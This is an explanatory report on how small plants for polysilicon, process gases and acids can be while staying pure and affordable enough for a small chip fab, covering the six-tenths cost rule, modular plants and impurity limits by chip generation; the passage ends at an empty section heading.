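# Minimum efficient scale for producing ultra-pure semiconductor materials

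## What chip factories need and what "minimum efficient scale" means

Chip factories, or fabs, use some of the purest materials that any industry makes. The limit on impurities depends on the material. It can be well under one part per billion for the most harmful elements in the silicon used for wafers, and a few parts per million for some gases and chemicals. Most of these materials now come from very large chemical plants. Minimum efficient scale is the size beyond which a plant gains little by growing further. Large plants are usually a sign that this size is large, but they don't prove that smaller plants would be inefficient.

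The question comes up in debates, such as Cotra and Lee's in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, about whether AI systems could one day keep making chips without human industry. Such systems would have to turn quartz into silicon and silicon into chips by themselves, and the smaller the plants that can do this, the less industry they would need at the start.

### The materials

A wafer is a thin disc cut from a single crystal of silicon. A fab builds chips on it in a hundred or more steps, adding thin layers, patterning them and removing the unwanted parts.

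A wafer begins as polysilicon, which is very pure silicon made of many small crystals. Wafer makers melt it and pull one large crystal from the melt. Among the bulk gases, nitrogen keeps air and moisture away from the wafer, and oxygen grows an insulating layer of glass on it. Among the specialty gases, silane deposits films of silicon, phosphine and diborane supply the traces of phosphorus and boron that set how well the silicon conducts, and gases containing fluorine or chlorine etch layers away. Wet chemicals, such as sulfuric acid, hydrofluoric acid and hydrogen peroxide, clean the surface between steps and dissolve films.

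Metals form the wiring. Many arrive at the fab as solid plates called sputtering targets. A beam of ions knocks atoms off these plates and onto the wafer. Precursors are volatile compounds that carry an element to the wafer, where they react and leave a thin film. Photoresists are coatings that become more or less soluble when exposed to light, so a fab can print a pattern in them and etch through the gaps.

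### Counting impurities

Suppliers state purity as the number of nines in the percentage. Material that is 99.9999% pure is 6N and has one part per million (ppm) of impurity. Each extra nine cuts the impurity tenfold, so 9N means one part per billion (ppb) and 12N means one part per trillion (ppt). These are parts by weight unless stated as parts by atoms. In a tonne of material, 1 ppm is a gram, 1 ppb is a milligram and 1 ppt is a microgram.

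The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the trade body of the American chip industry, says chips need silicon of 11N purity or better, and solar cells need 6N to 10N. A grain of table salt, which weighs about 60 micrograms, would reduce a tonne of perfectly pure silicon to 10N, which is pure enough for a solar panel but below the stated requirement for chips.

The eleven-nines (11N) figure, however, leaves out some impurities, including carbon. *Analysis of the Electricity Consumption for the Production of Electronic-Grade Polysilicon* (Brailovsky, Gervais and Nold, 2025), a study for the German producer Wacker, lists the limits in the Chinese national standard. The strictest class allows a combined 5 × 10¹¹ atoms of boron and aluminium per cubic centimetre. Since a cubic centimetre of silicon has about 5 × 10²² atoms, this is 10 ppt by atoms, or 11N. The same class allows 10¹⁵ atoms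 of carbon per cubic centimetre, or 20 ppb by atoms, so the purest polysilicon in the standard is 7N when carbon is counted.

Boron changes how silicon conducts electricity and carbon hardly does, so the industry bases its count of nines (as in 99.9999% pure) on the elements that do the most harm. Purity therefore means meeting a list of separate limits, and a small producer may easily meet most of them but fail one.

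### Two different minimums

The Open University defines minimum efficient scale as the output at which long-run average cost first reaches its lowest level. *Minimum Efficient Plant Size*, from the Regulation Body of Knowledge, defines it more loosely as the smallest plant that operates "relatively close" to the minimum average cost of a larger one. The looser definition is more useful for chemicals, because cost per kilogram may keep falling slowly as plants grow and never reach a minimum.

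Smallest workable scale is something else. It is the smallest output at which a process still reaches the required purity, whatever it costs.

An invented example shows how far the minimum efficient scale can be from the smallest workable scale. A plant making 10,000 tonnes of an acid a year spends $1.00 a kilogram, and no larger plant does better. The cost rises to $1.08 at 1,000 tonnes, $2 at 100 tonnes and $40 at one tonne. Below one tonne, the acid picks up too much contamination from its vessels to meet the specification. The minimum efficient scale is about 1,000 tonnes if the cost must be within 10% of the lowest, and several times higher if it must be within 5%. The smallest workable scale is one tonne in both cases.

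Minimum efficient scale matters when producers compete on price. It shifts with wages, interest rates and the cost of electricity, and a producer with no competitors can ignore it. The smallest workable scale depends instead on physics and chemistry. For example, a vessel one-tenth the size in every dimension holds a thousandth of the liquid but has a hundredth of the wall area, so each kilogram of liquid touches ten times as much surface from which impurities can leach. Tariffs and subsidies don't change this, though a better lining might reduce the leaching.

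The most common error on this subject is to confuse the two minimums, the scale needed to make pure silicon and the scale needed to stay in business. The error is easy to make because people who know the industry well often describe what is economical as necessary. For example, the Semiconductor Industry Association told the US government, in comments on possible tariffs, that makers of chip-grade polysilicon must also produce large volumes of solar grade to get economies of scale. They may need those volumes to stay in business, but they don't need them to make pure silicon. *Polysilicon Uses* (Bernreuter 2020) recounts that from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s, producers made hyper-pure polysilicon for the semiconductor industry alone, and the few solar companies relied on that industry's scrap.

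Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Manufacturers* reports that the chemicals company OCI opened a polysilicon plant at Gunsan, Korea, in 2008. The plant reached 9N purity immediately and 10N a year later, and OCI expanded it to 52,000 tonnes a year. In February 2020 OCI shut nearly all of it because Chinese plants with cheaper electricity had pushed the price too low, not because of any problem with purity. The one unit OCI kept, a small part of the site, now makes electronic-grade polysilicon, which is pure enough for chips.

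### A small factory for worked examples

This report defines a "small" amount of material by the needs of a reference fab, an imaginary factory that starts 1,000 silicon wafers of 200 mm diameter each month. That is a low volume by commercial standards. *The 1.7 Kilogram Microchip* (Williams, Ayres and Heller, 2002), a study of the energy and materials used to make a memory chip, cites a typical 1990s fab that processed 40,000 wafers a month, though they were smaller in diameter.

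A 200 mm wafer is 725 micrometres thick. Its weight follows from its area, its thickness and the density of silicon:

314 cm² × 0.0725 cm × 2.33 g/cm³ ≈ 53 g

The 12,000 wafers that the reference fab starts in a year therefore hold about 640 kg of silicon. The fab's suppliers need more polysilicon than that, because much of it is lost before the wafers are finished. Crystal growers discard the last of the melt, where impurities collect. They cut off the ends of the crystal and grind its sides to an even diameter. Sawing turns some of the crystal to dust, and lapping, etching and polishing each remove a little more.

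Williams and colleagues give published yields of 50% from polysilicon to crystal and 56% from crystal to wafer, or 28% overall. At that rate, the reference fab would need 2.3 tonnes of polysilicon a year. But the sources for these figures date from the 1990s, and world totals suggest the yield is higher today. SEMI (2026), the trade association for chip equipment and materials, reports that wafer makers shipped 12,973 million square inches of silicon in 2025, which weighs 14,100 to 15,100 tonnes at the usual thicknesses. The Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that chips would take 33,500 tonnes of polysilicon that year, which implies an overall yield of 42 to 45%.

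This check is rough because it compares a forecast with actual shipments and ignores changes in stocks. Still, it supports a yield of 40 to 50%, which means the factory needs about 1.5 tonnes of polysilicon a year, or 125 g per wafer. A solid cube of silicon weighing 1.5 tonnes would be 86 cm on a side. A novice crystal grower would probably have a lower yield than the industry average, so the older figure of 2.3 tonnes may be a safer guide for such a producer.

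The energy needed is also modest. Williams and colleagues estimate that each kilogram of finished wafer takes 2,130 kWh to make, counting every stage from quartz onwards. For the reference fab, this is a steady draw of about 155 kW, roughly a quarter of what the fab itself would use at their figure of 1.5 kWh per square centimetre of wafer.

The other materials are harder to estimate. The best itemised list in the same study comes from an unnamed fab in western Europe, which reported its consumption around 2000. Multiplying its figures by the 3.77 million square centimetres of wafer that the reference fab starts each year gives the following amounts.

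| Material | Grams per cm² of wafer | Reference fab, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 440 | 1,700 tonnes |
| Oxygen, argon, helium and hydrogen | 4.9 | 19 tonnes |
| Acids and bases | 23 | 87 tonnes |
| Lithography chemicals, including solvents, developer and hydrogen peroxide | 14 | 54 tonnes |
| Etching gases | 0.23 | 870 kg |
| Silane | 0.0078 | 29 kg |
| Phosphine | 0.000017 | 64 g |
| Arsine | 0.0000043 | 16 g |

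The table is reliable only for orders of magnitude. Its weights for acids and bases include the water they are dissolved in. It has no entry for photoresist or sputtering targets, and it lists tungsten hexafluoride as an etching gas, although it belongs with the precursors because it deposits a film of tungsten. Williams and colleagues found estimates of chemical use, excluding bulk gases, that ranged from about 10 to 610 grams per square centimetre, compared with 45 for this fab. They attributed most of the spread to differences in process and date.

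Even rough figures show that "a small plant" cannot mean the same thing for every material. The reference fab uses a hundred million times as much nitrogen as arsine. It uses enough nitrogen to justify a separation unit next door, but the arsine it uses in a year weighs less than a slice of bread, and even the smallest chemical plant would make far more than that.

### The distance from present plants

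Polysilicon lies between these extremes, and its mismatch with existing industry is the most striking. According to Bernreuter Research, the largest producer, the Chinese company Tongwei, can make about 910,000 tonnes a year at three sites, each with a capacity of at least 275,000 tonnes. Several competitors run plants that can make 100,000 tonnes or more a year, and a 100,000-tonne plant produces the reference fab's annual supply in eight minutes.

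These giant plants exist to supply the solar industry. In a Semiconductor Industry Association forecast, chips account for only 2.4% of polysilicon demand. According to Bernreuter, demand from chipmakers roughly doubled between 1995 and 2014, while demand from solar companies grew 167-fold. Plants that make chip-grade polysilicon can be much smaller. OCI's remaining capacity at Gunsan, for example, is 4,700 tonnes. Brailovsky and colleagues even list smaller deposition reactors among the features that distinguish electronic grade from solar grade, so higher purity does not require bigger equipment, at least at this step.

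None of this brings the figure down to 1.5 tonnes. Gunsan could supply about 3,000 reference fabs. In 2004, Emei Semiconductor's plant was so small that Bernreuter Research calls its role in the market negligible, yet it could make 100 tonnes a year, enough for more than sixty reference fabs.

A producer sized to supply the reference fab would certainly spend more per kilogram, but the difference might matter little to the fab. The Semiconductor Industry Association puts the fair value of American solar-grade polysilicon at $24 a kilogram, or $3 for the 125 g needed for each wafer. At ten times that price, the polysilicon would come to $30 a wafer, while the revenue and area that SEMI reports imply an average price of about $43 for a blank wafer of this size.

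Chip-grade polysilicon costs more than solar grade, up to 30 times as much according to an estimate the association quotes. Thirty times the American price would make the polysilicon in a wafer worth $90, twice what the finished wafer sells for, so chip-grade material cannot typically cost that much. A polysilicon plant far below minimum efficient scale could therefore still be useful to a fab with no other supplier, if the plant could reach the required purity.

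## Why small chemical plants cost more per kilogram, and whether modular plants avoid it

Chemical engineers often estimate the cost of a new plant from the known cost of a similar plant of a different size. If a plant with capacity Q₁ costs C₁, a plant with capacity Q₂ costs roughly:

C₂ = C₁ × (Q₂ / Q₁)^0.6

Under the six-tenths rule, the cost of building a plant rises with its capacity raised to the power 0.6, which is called the scaling exponent. A plant with half the capacity therefore costs 66% as much, or 32% more per kilogram of capacity. At a tenth of the capacity, each kilogram costs 2.5 times as much. If the exponent were 1, the cost per kilogram of capacity would be the same at every size, and the further it falls below 1, the more small plants cost per kilogram relative to large ones.

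### Where the rule comes from

Geometry explains most of the rule. A small vessel has more wall per litre than a large one because surface area grows as the square of length and volume as the cube. Surface area therefore grows as volume to the power of two-thirds. *Applying Scaling Laws in Process Engineering* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2019) calls this the square-cube law. If a vessel's price is proportional to its surface area and its output to its volume, the exponent should be about 0.67.

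A pressure gauge or a set of drawings costs about the same for a large tank as for a small one, which lowers the exponent. High pressure raises it, because the wall of a pressure vessel has to thicken in proportion to its diameter, so the weight of steel grows as fast as the volume.

The rule came from experience. Whitesides (2012), in *Process Equipment Cost Estimating by Ratio and Proportion*, tried to find out who invented it but could not. The earliest mention he found is a December 1947 article by Roger Williams Jr. in *Chemical Engineering*. Whitesides considers the rule accurate to within 20% for a single piece of equipment.

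### Measured exponents

Exponents for real equipment vary widely around 0.6. *Cost Estimation*, a chapter with 1990 prices from the plant-design textbook by Peters and Timmerhaus, lists exponents from 0.27 for a cast-iron kettle to 1.20 for one type of distillation tray. Whitesides gives another list, condensed from a 1969 survey, and Process Engineering's *Cost/Capacity Relationships from first principles* (2000) gives an exponent for distillation columns. The last column of the table shows the cost penalty for small size that each exponent implies.

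| Item | Exponent | Cost per unit of capacity at one-tenth the size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast-iron kettle | 0.27 | 5.4 times | Peters and Timmerhaus |
| Glass-lined reactor | 0.54 | 2.9 times | Peters and Timmerhaus |
| Carbon-steel pressure vessel | 0.60 | 2.5 times | Whitesides |
| Stainless-steel tank | 0.68 | 2.1 times | Whitesides |
| Distillation column with trays | 0.73 | 1.9 times | Process Engineering |
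| Multistage air compressor | 0.75 | 1.8 times | Whitesides |
| Whole chlorine plant | 0.45 | 3.5 times | Peters and Timmerhaus |
| Whole nitric acid plant | 0.60 | 2.5 times | Peters and Timmerhaus |
| Whole hydrofluoric acid plant | 0.68 | 2.1 times | Peters and Timmerhaus |
| Operating labour | 0.20 to 0.25 | 5.6 to 6.3 times | Peters and Timmerhaus |

These numbers are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. For a centrifugal pump sized by its power, Whitesides gives 0.67 and Peters and Timmerhaus give 0.33. The acid plants in the table make ordinary industrial acid. A plant that purifies acid for chips uses different equipment, so its cost may scale differently.

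Labour has the lowest exponent in the table. An operator does the same job watching a narrow distillation column as a wide one, so a plant with a tenth of the output still needs more than half the crew. Much of the construction work scales the same way. Peters and Timmerhaus give an exponent of zero for the labour of installing a heat exchanger, because a crane takes as long to lift a small one as a large one.

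### Where the rule fails

The rule works best when the two plants are close in capacity. Peters and Timmerhaus advise against using it beyond a tenfold range of capacity, and their exponents for whole plants apply only from about one-third to three times the original plant's capacity. The reference fab needs 1.5 tonnes of polysilicon a year, but the plants with published cost estimates make hundreds or thousands of times as much.

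Applying the rule to much smaller plants tends to underestimate their cost. A whole plant's exponent is the average of its parts' exponents, weighted by cost, and an earlier part of the *Process Engineering* article gives a range of 0.6 to 0.75 for most plants. But the weights change as the plant shrinks. Suppose half the cost of a plant is in items with an exponent of 1 and half in items with an exponent of 0.3. The average is 0.65, which predicts that a plant one-fortieth the size costs 3.6 times as much per kilogram of capacity. Scaling the two halves separately gives 7.1 times, because the items with the lower exponent make up almost all of the smaller plant's cost.

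Some costs hardly shrink with the size of the plant. A producer of ultra-pure material has to measure impurities at parts per billion or lower, and an instrument that can do this costs the same whether it checks one kilogram a day or ten tonnes. If a laboratory costs $1 million a year to run (an invented figure), it adds $1 per kilogram at a plant making 1,000 tonnes a year, $40 at 25 tonnes and $667 at 1.5 tonnes.

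The six-tenths rule errs in the other direction when a plant grows by adding identical units. Ten identical reactors cost about ten times as much as one, so the exponent for that part of the plant is close to 1, and a small plant can buy fewer reactors. In *Economics of Polysilicon Processes*, Yaws, Li and Chou compared their cost estimate with a 500-tonne polysilicon expansion that Wacker had announced for $13 million in 1980. They doubled Wacker's figure to represent 1,000 tonnes and adjusted it for inflation, which gave $31.2 million. The six-tenths rule would have given about $24 million. When a listener asked why he had used a linear factor, Yaws replied that he had assumed most of the money was for reactors.

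### A worked example: silicon at 25 tonnes a year

The same study is a useful base for an illustration because it breaks down the cost of a complete polysilicon plant. The plant uses the standard method, the Siemens process, which distils trichlorosilane (a liquid compound of silicon, hydrogen and chlorine) to high purity, then turns the vapour back into silicon on electrically heated rods. Yaws and colleagues designed the plant on paper to make 1,000 tonnes a year, and estimated $60 million of fixed capital and a product cost of $29.49 a kilogram in 1985 dollars, before any profit.

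They also broke that cost down by input. Plant investment accounts for $11.56, utilities (mostly electricity) for $7.73, raw materials for $4.09 and labour for $1.90. The remaining $4.21 is largely administration, sales and research. Another listener asked what a 200-tonne plant would cost, and Yaws said only that it would cost more, because he had not done the analysis.

The six-tenths rule gives a rough estimate of the cost per kilogram at 200 tonnes and at 25 tonnes, about the size of the Metkem plant in India (described in a later section). The table below scales plant investment with an exponent of 0.6 and labour with an exponent of 0.25, the upper figure from Peters and Timmerhaus. It leaves the other costs per kilogram unchanged.

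| 1985 dollars per kg | 1,000 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant investment | 11.56 | 22 | 51 |
| Utilities | 7.73 | 8 | 8 |
| Raw materials | 4.09 | 4 | 4 |
| Labour | 1.90 | 6 | 30 |
| Other | 4.21 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **29.49** | **44** | **97** |
| Fixed capital | $60 million | $23 million | $6.6 million |

The 25-tonne plant costs about a ninth as much to build as the large one but makes only a fortieth as much silicon, so its capital cost per kilogram is 4.4 times as high. Labour cost per kilogram rises even faster, going from 6% of the product cost to 31%. At the $12 an hour that Yaws and colleagues assume, the labour budget covers about 18 people at any moment in the large plant and seven in the small one. Seven is a believable crew for a plant that runs day and night, which gives some support for the exponent.

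At $97 a kilogram, the 125 g of polysilicon needed for each wafer costs about $12 in 1985 dollars, compared with less than $4 from the large plant. American consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so that $12 is about $36 today, not far below the $43 price of a finished blank wafer. Polysilicon at that price would ruin a company selling wafers on the open market, but a fab with no other supplier could afford it.

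The total could easily be wrong by a third in either direction. If half the capital is in deposition reactors, and their cost is proportional to output, the total falls to about $77. But the original estimate sets administration, sales and research at 15% of the manufacturing cost, and keeping that percentage raises the total to $107. Small reactors also waste electricity. If the small plant used 220 kWh per kilogram instead of the 120 kWh that Yaws and colleagues assume, the extra electricity would add another $5, based on their figures. The calculation also doesn't set a minimum cost for the laboratory.

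The rule gives implausible results at the scale of the reference fab. For 1.5 tonnes a year, it puts the cost of a complete plant at $1.2 million and the cost of silicon at about $420 a kilogram. No data support the rule at that size, and $1.2 million may not even cover the equipment that a plant needs regardless of output.

### Why actual plants don't settle the exponent

Measuring the exponent from real polysilicon plants would be better. *Reducing Polysilicon Materials Costs* (Jan Maurits, Photovoltaics International, 2011) puts the capital cost of a 10,000-tonne plant at $800 million to $1.1 billion, depending on whether the builder expands an existing plant, uses an industrial park or starts on empty land. That is $80 to $110 per kilogram of annual capacity, compared with $60 in the 1985 estimate for a plant one-tenth the size.

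Without adjustment for inflation, the two estimates give an exponent of 1.1 to 1.3, which would mean that large plants cost more per kilogram than small ones. Inflation explains part of this. Whitesides quotes a chemical plant cost index that rose from 325 in 1985 to about 500 in 2006, and raising the older estimate to 2006 prices lowers the exponent to between 0.94 and 1.08. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in what the estimates cover. Yaws and colleagues costed a preliminary design and called their results "semi-quantitative". Maurits described plants that companies were building during a solar boom, with duplicate equipment and, if built on empty land, their own roads and utilities.

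Other pairs of figures give equally strange exponents. A press report in the 1985 study's reference list describes a planned 5,000-tonne plant costing $80 million, which would imply an exponent of 0.18. Chemical Engineering (2024), the trade magazine, warns that comparing plants that are not similar enough can badly distort an estimate. Estimating an exponent requires plants of the same design, date and scope, which these polysilicon figures don't provide.

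Maurits writes that before 1999, a plant making 2,500 tonnes a year counted as large. He says companies moved to 10,000-tonne plants because larger plants have lower labour costs per kilogram and let companies negotiate lower prices for electricity and materials.

### The case for many small units

Modular plants are an attempt to avoid the six-tenths rule. A company builds small standard units in a factory, rather than one large plant on site, then mounts them on steel frames (skids) or inside shipping containers and connects them where they are needed. It raises output by adding identical units, which engineers call numbering up.

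The first attraction of numbering up is that a company tests the same unit it will use in production. Scaling up a chemical process normally means working out again how the contents mix and cool in a larger vessel. Chemical Processing's *Pilot Plants Are Getting Smarter and Smaller* notes that a test plant can be too small to reveal effects that appear only at full size. Numbering up avoids this problem because the units stay the same size.

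Microreactors also have a physical advantage because their ingredients flow through channels about a millimetre wide or less. A round channel half a millimetre across has 2,000 times as much wall per litre of liquid as a pipe one metre across, so heat escapes almost as soon as a reaction releases it. The ingredients also mix quickly because molecules travel only a short distance. Chemists can therefore run a reaction hotter or more concentrated than would be safe in a large tank, and get the same output from a much smaller volume.

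Repetition is the other source of savings. *The economics of numbering up a chemical process enterprise*, a 2019 paper by Weber and Snowden-Swan from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, collects evidence on how costs fall as companies gain experience. For plants built on site, each doubling of experience cuts construction cost by at most about 10%. An older survey of more than 40 chemical processes, by Edward Merrow of the RAND Corporation, found an average reduction of about 20%, counting experience in operation as well as construction.

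Weber and Snowden-Swan estimate the cost of a small plant that turns sewage sludge or manure into ten barrels of oil a day. The first would cost about $1.7 million. The 1,500th would cost about $550,000 if each doubling of the number built cuts the cost per plant by 10%, or $160,000 if each doubling cuts it by 20%. They call the costs "plausible but highly uncertain", partly because they had scaled equipment prices down much too far.

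Replacing one large plant with many small ones sacrifices economies of scale, but the company can recover some of the cost by learning from each plant it builds. Suppose it builds N small plants, each with 1/N of the large plant's capacity. Under the six-tenths rule, the first small plant costs N^0.4 times as much per kilogram of capacity as the large one. If each doubling of the number of plants built multiplies cost by p, the Nth plant costs N^(log₂ p) times as much as the first. The two effects cancel when p = 2^(−0.4), or about 0.76. Learning therefore has to cut costs by about 24% per doubling for even the last small plant to match the large one, whatever the value of N.

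That is faster than the average in Merrow's survey, and polysilicon plant costs would probably fall more slowly than average. His formula predicts smaller savings from repetition for processes that handle solids and larger savings for those with many steps. With synthesis, purification, deposition and recycling counted as four steps, it gives a saving of about 14% per doubling. At that rate, the fortieth 25-tonne plant would still cost twice as much per kilogram of capacity as a single 1,000-tonne plant, and a company would need to build about 900 small plants to match the large plant's cost per kilogram. At 20%, it would need to build about 100. A producer supplying one small fab builds only one plant, so it gets no savings from repetition unless it can buy a design that others have already built many times.

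### What modular projects have achieved

The largest European trial was the F³ Factory project, which ran from 2009 to 2013 with a budget of €30 million and 26 partners, including BASF, Bayer and Evonik. The partners fitted reactors and separators into standard containers, according to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's site for research results. Each container connected to a "backbone", a building that supplied power, cooling and other services. SusChem's *F3 Factory project case studies* (2013) describes the containers as 20-foot freight containers.

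CORDIS reports that the project planned a demonstration plant for 0.1 to 30 kg an hour. That range covers both the reference fab's polysilicon use, 0.17 kg an hour, and the output of a 25-tonne-a-year plant, about 3 kg an hour if it runs all year.

SusChem estimates that modular plants could save up to 40% of capital cost and up to 20% of operating cost. These are the best results across several products. For polysilicon, even a 40% saving would not remove the 25-tonne plant's capital penalty, but would reduce it from 4.4 times to 2.6 times.

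Arkema studied acrylic acid, a bulk chemical, and found that several medium-sized plants could compete with one very large one. The smaller plants had higher capital and labour costs per tonne, but they had lower transport costs, and the company could keep each one busy by adding plants only as demand grew. The net value of the project was 30% higher with three plants than with one. But Arkema's medium-sized plants were to make 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a year, about a thousand times the output of the 25-tonne silicon plant.

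Two other projects ran into obstacles that also matter for ultra-pure materials. Rhodia-Solvay estimated that it could cut investment in a 10,000-tonne polymer unit by 30 to 50%, but only by drastically simplifying the equipment. Chlorine compounds in the process required a more expensive stainless steel, and strict limits on leftover ingredients made simpler equipment harder to use. Procter & Gamble tried to make detergent ingredients in small plants near its customers. Its new reactors worked in the laboratory, but the company had trouble scaling one up to the output it wanted, and dispersed production remained economically difficult.

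The Construction Industry Institute's *How modular chemical process intensification compares with conventional approaches* reports a much larger saving. In one case study, a modular plant took up 1/250 of the space of a comparable conventional plant, took 70% less time to build and cost 87% less. That saving would more than cancel the penalty at 25 tonnes. But it came from redesigning the process around much smaller equipment, so it is weak evidence for savings in a process that still needs distillation columns and heated rods.

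Tube's *DECHEMA VDI position paper on the evaluation of modular plant concepts* summarises guidance from two German engineering bodies, which concluded that no way of building a plant is in principle better than the others. They see modular plants as most useful where products change quickly or the plant may have to move.

### Which steps suit microreactors

Microreactors suit fast reactions between liquids or gases, especially those that release a lot of heat or involve chemicals that are dangerous to store. Several chipmaking materials involve such reactions. Procter & Gamble's partners built a microreactor that turns sulfur dioxide into sulfur trioxide, which is also a main step in making sulfuric acid. The microreactor converted at least as much of the gas as conventional equipment. Weber and Snowden-Swan name hydrogen peroxide among the reactive chemicals worth making close to the user.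 Precursors are also good candidates, since a fab needs little of each and many react violently with air or water.

In silicon production, the step best suited to a modular plant is part of making silane, the gas that some producers use instead of trichlorosilane. Yaws and colleagues describe how liquid trichlorosilane passes over a catalyst at about 60°C and rearranges into other chlorosilanes, which further steps turn into silane. Nothing solid forms, so the reactor can be a small tube packed with catalyst.

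Solids are much harder to handle in narrow channels. The first step of the Siemens process blows hydrogen chloride gas through a bed of silicon powder at 300 to 350°C, and the powder would quickly block such a channel. Fine particles suspended in a liquid are less of a problem. AstraZeneca and its partners in the F³ Factory project built a microreactor that handles a suspended solid catalyst, and completed a reaction in 38 seconds at 60°C. But the catalyst only had to pass through the reactor, while silicon powder has to stay in place until the gas consumes it.

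Depositing the silicon is even harder because the product is a solid that grows on hot surfaces. Yaws and colleagues cite growth rates of 4 to 8 micrometres a minute for silane on heated rods. At 5 micrometres a minute on each wall, a channel half a millimetre wide would close in 50 minutes.

Companies already expand by adding more rod reactors, so these reactors can be modular without microchannels. But small ones use more energy per kilogram. Maurits reports that reactors with 12 to 24 rods use 90 to 200 kWh per kilogram, while those with 48 or more use less than 50. With more rods in one vessel, more of the heat leaving each rod reaches another rod and less is lost to the wall.

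Microreactors, like any small vessel, have a large wall area for their volume, which removes heat well but also increases the leaching of impurities from the walls into the product. Most work on microreactors can ignore this because it doesn't require such high purity. The material spends less time in the reactor, which offsets some of the leaching, but a producer would have to show for each material that the product stays clean enough for chips.

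### What does not number up

Reactors are a fairly small part of a chemical plant's capital cost. For a plant that processes fluids, Peters and Timmerhaus estimate that every $100 of delivered equipment requires $66 of piping, $70 of services such as steam, power and waste treatment, and $18 of instruments and controls. Installation, buildings, engineering and other costs bring the total, including the equipment, to $483. On an undeveloped site, it can be twice that. Halving the price of every reactor might therefore save less than a tenth of the capital.

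Purification is the hardest part of an ultra-pure materials plant to scale down. The number of distillation columns depends on which impurities a producer has to remove, so a plant making 25 tonnes needs as many separations in sequence as one making 1,000 tonnes. The smaller plant's columns can be thinner, but each still needs its own heater, condenser, pumps and sensors. Running two small sets of columns side by side doubles the number of controls without making the product any purer. The equipment that recycles by-products is also hard to scale down.

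Safety systems also have a minimum size. Maurits recommends two independent power lines for a polysilicon plant, because a power failure can be dangerous as well as expensive. A plant handling hydrogen and chlorosilanes needs leak detectors, gas treatment and trained staff, however little it makes. But small plants hold less material that could burn or escape, which reduces the harm from an accident and may allow simpler protection.

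Plants can share many of these costs more easily than they can reduce them. One laboratory can serve forty units on the same site, but if the units were scattered, each would need its own laboratory or a way to send samples out without contaminating them. Units making different products can also share, as at the F³ Factory site, where Evonik and Bayer ran containers for unrelated processes at the same time on the same backbone. Small plants making silicon, acids and gases beside a fab could likewise share power, waste treatment, safety crews and instruments, although each material would still need its own purification equipment.

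## How much purity older generations of chips require

The purification equipment a plant needs depends on which chips its customer makes. Engineers name each generation of chip manufacturing, or process node, after a length. The 10-micrometre (µm) node dates from the early 1970s and the 180-nanometre (nm) node from about 1999. Those lengths roughly matched the width of the smallest features on the chip, but newer names such as "5 nm" are mostly labels. A fab that uses an older node makes much less powerful chips but can tolerate far more of most impurities.

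### How impurities ruin a chip

Metals such as iron and copper do harm inside the silicon. A transistor works by moving charge carriers, which are free electrons and the mobile gaps that missing electrons leave. A metal atom is a trap where the two kinds of carrier meet and cancel out. The average time that a carrier survives is its lifetime:

τ = 1 / (σ × v × N)

The carrier lifetime is 1/(Nvσ), where N is the number of metal atoms per cubic centimetre, v is the speed of the carriers and σ is the area within which an atom captures one. With plausible values of 10⁻¹⁴ cm² for σ and 10⁷ cm/s for v, 10¹² metal atoms per cubic centimetre (20 ppt by atoms) limit the lifetime to 10 microseconds. Short lifetimes weaken the bipolar transistors that dominated the 1950s and 1960s and let charge leak out of memory cells.

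Very little metal on the surface is enough to do this, because furnace heat spreads it through the wafer. If a 200 mm wafer has one iron atom for every 7,000 silicon atoms on its surface, the iron spreads to a concentration of slightly more than 10¹² atoms per cubic centimetre. Kiel University's *Processes and Materials I*, a course on the memory chips of the late 1990s, warns students never to touch a wafer with metal tweezers, because they can ruin it with less iron than instruments can detect. Metals also weaken the gate oxide, the thin layer of glass under a transistor's control electrode, and thinner oxides have less margin for weak spots.

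Sodium does a different kind of damage. Its ions drift through the gate oxide whenever there is a voltage across it, and their positive charge shifts the threshold, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. In the mid-1960s, researchers at Fairchild Semiconductor traced the instability of early transistors to sodium. The largest shift it can cause is:

ΔV = q × n × d / ε

In this formula, q is the charge of one ion, n is the number of ions per square centimetre, d is the thickness of the oxide and ε is its permittivity, 3.45 × 10⁻¹³ farads per centimetre. In an oxide 100 nm thick, typical of the early 1970s, 10¹¹ sodium ions per square centimetre shift the threshold by up to 0.46 volts, enough to stop many circuits from working. In a 4 nm oxide, roughly that of the 180 nm node, the same number of ions shifts it by up to 0.02 volts. Sodium is therefore an exception to the general pattern,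 because a given amount harms an old chip more than a newer one.

Fabs deliberately add traces of elements such as boron and phosphorus, called dopants. Stray boron and phosphorus add to these dopants or cancel them. Smaller transistors contain fewer dopant atoms, so a few stray atoms matter more.

### Particles and yield

A particle that lands on a wafer can do mechanical harm by blocking the light that prints a pattern, breaking a wire, or bridging two wires that should be separate. As a working rule, a particle is dangerous if it is at least half as wide as the smallest feature. ITRS's *Yield Enhancement* (2001), a chapter of the chip industry's shared technology roadmap, uses this rule to put the critical size at 65 nm for the 130 nm node. IRDS's *Yield Enhancement* (2024), from the roadmap that replaced it, puts it at 3 nm for the most harmful particles on leading chips. The optical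 counters that monitor water can detect particles only down to about 20 nm, and they miss many particles of that size. At the 10 µm node, the critical size is 5 µm, and particles that large are easy to see with an ordinary microscope.

Small particles greatly outnumber large ones. ITRS assumes that the number of particles at each size falls with the cube of the size, so the number above a given size falls with its square. Each new generation of chips has features about 0.7 times as wide as the last, which roughly doubles the number of particles large enough to cause defects in the same water or air. Between the 10 µm and 130 nm nodes, that number rises about 6,000-fold.

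Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If fatal defects fall at random, the chance that a chip has none is:

Y = exp(−AD)

The fraction of chips that work, called the yield, is exp(−AD), where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Intel's 4004, a 1971 microprocessor with 10 µm features, had an area of about 0.12 cm². With one fatal defect per square centimetre, its yield would be exp(−0.12), or 89%. The largest chips today cover about 8 cm², and at the same defect density their yield would be exp(−8), or 0.03%. Roughly two dozen of them fit on a 200 mm wafer, so a fab would get one working chip from about every 120 wafers.

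Real defects tend to cluster, so large chips do somewhat better than the formula predicts. But the comparison still overstates the large chip's yield, because it holds D constant even though smaller features make more of the particles fatal. Modern chips also go through more steps, and each can add defects. The ITRS lists 490 steps at the 130 nm node and forecasts 690 at 22 nm.

### Limits by generation

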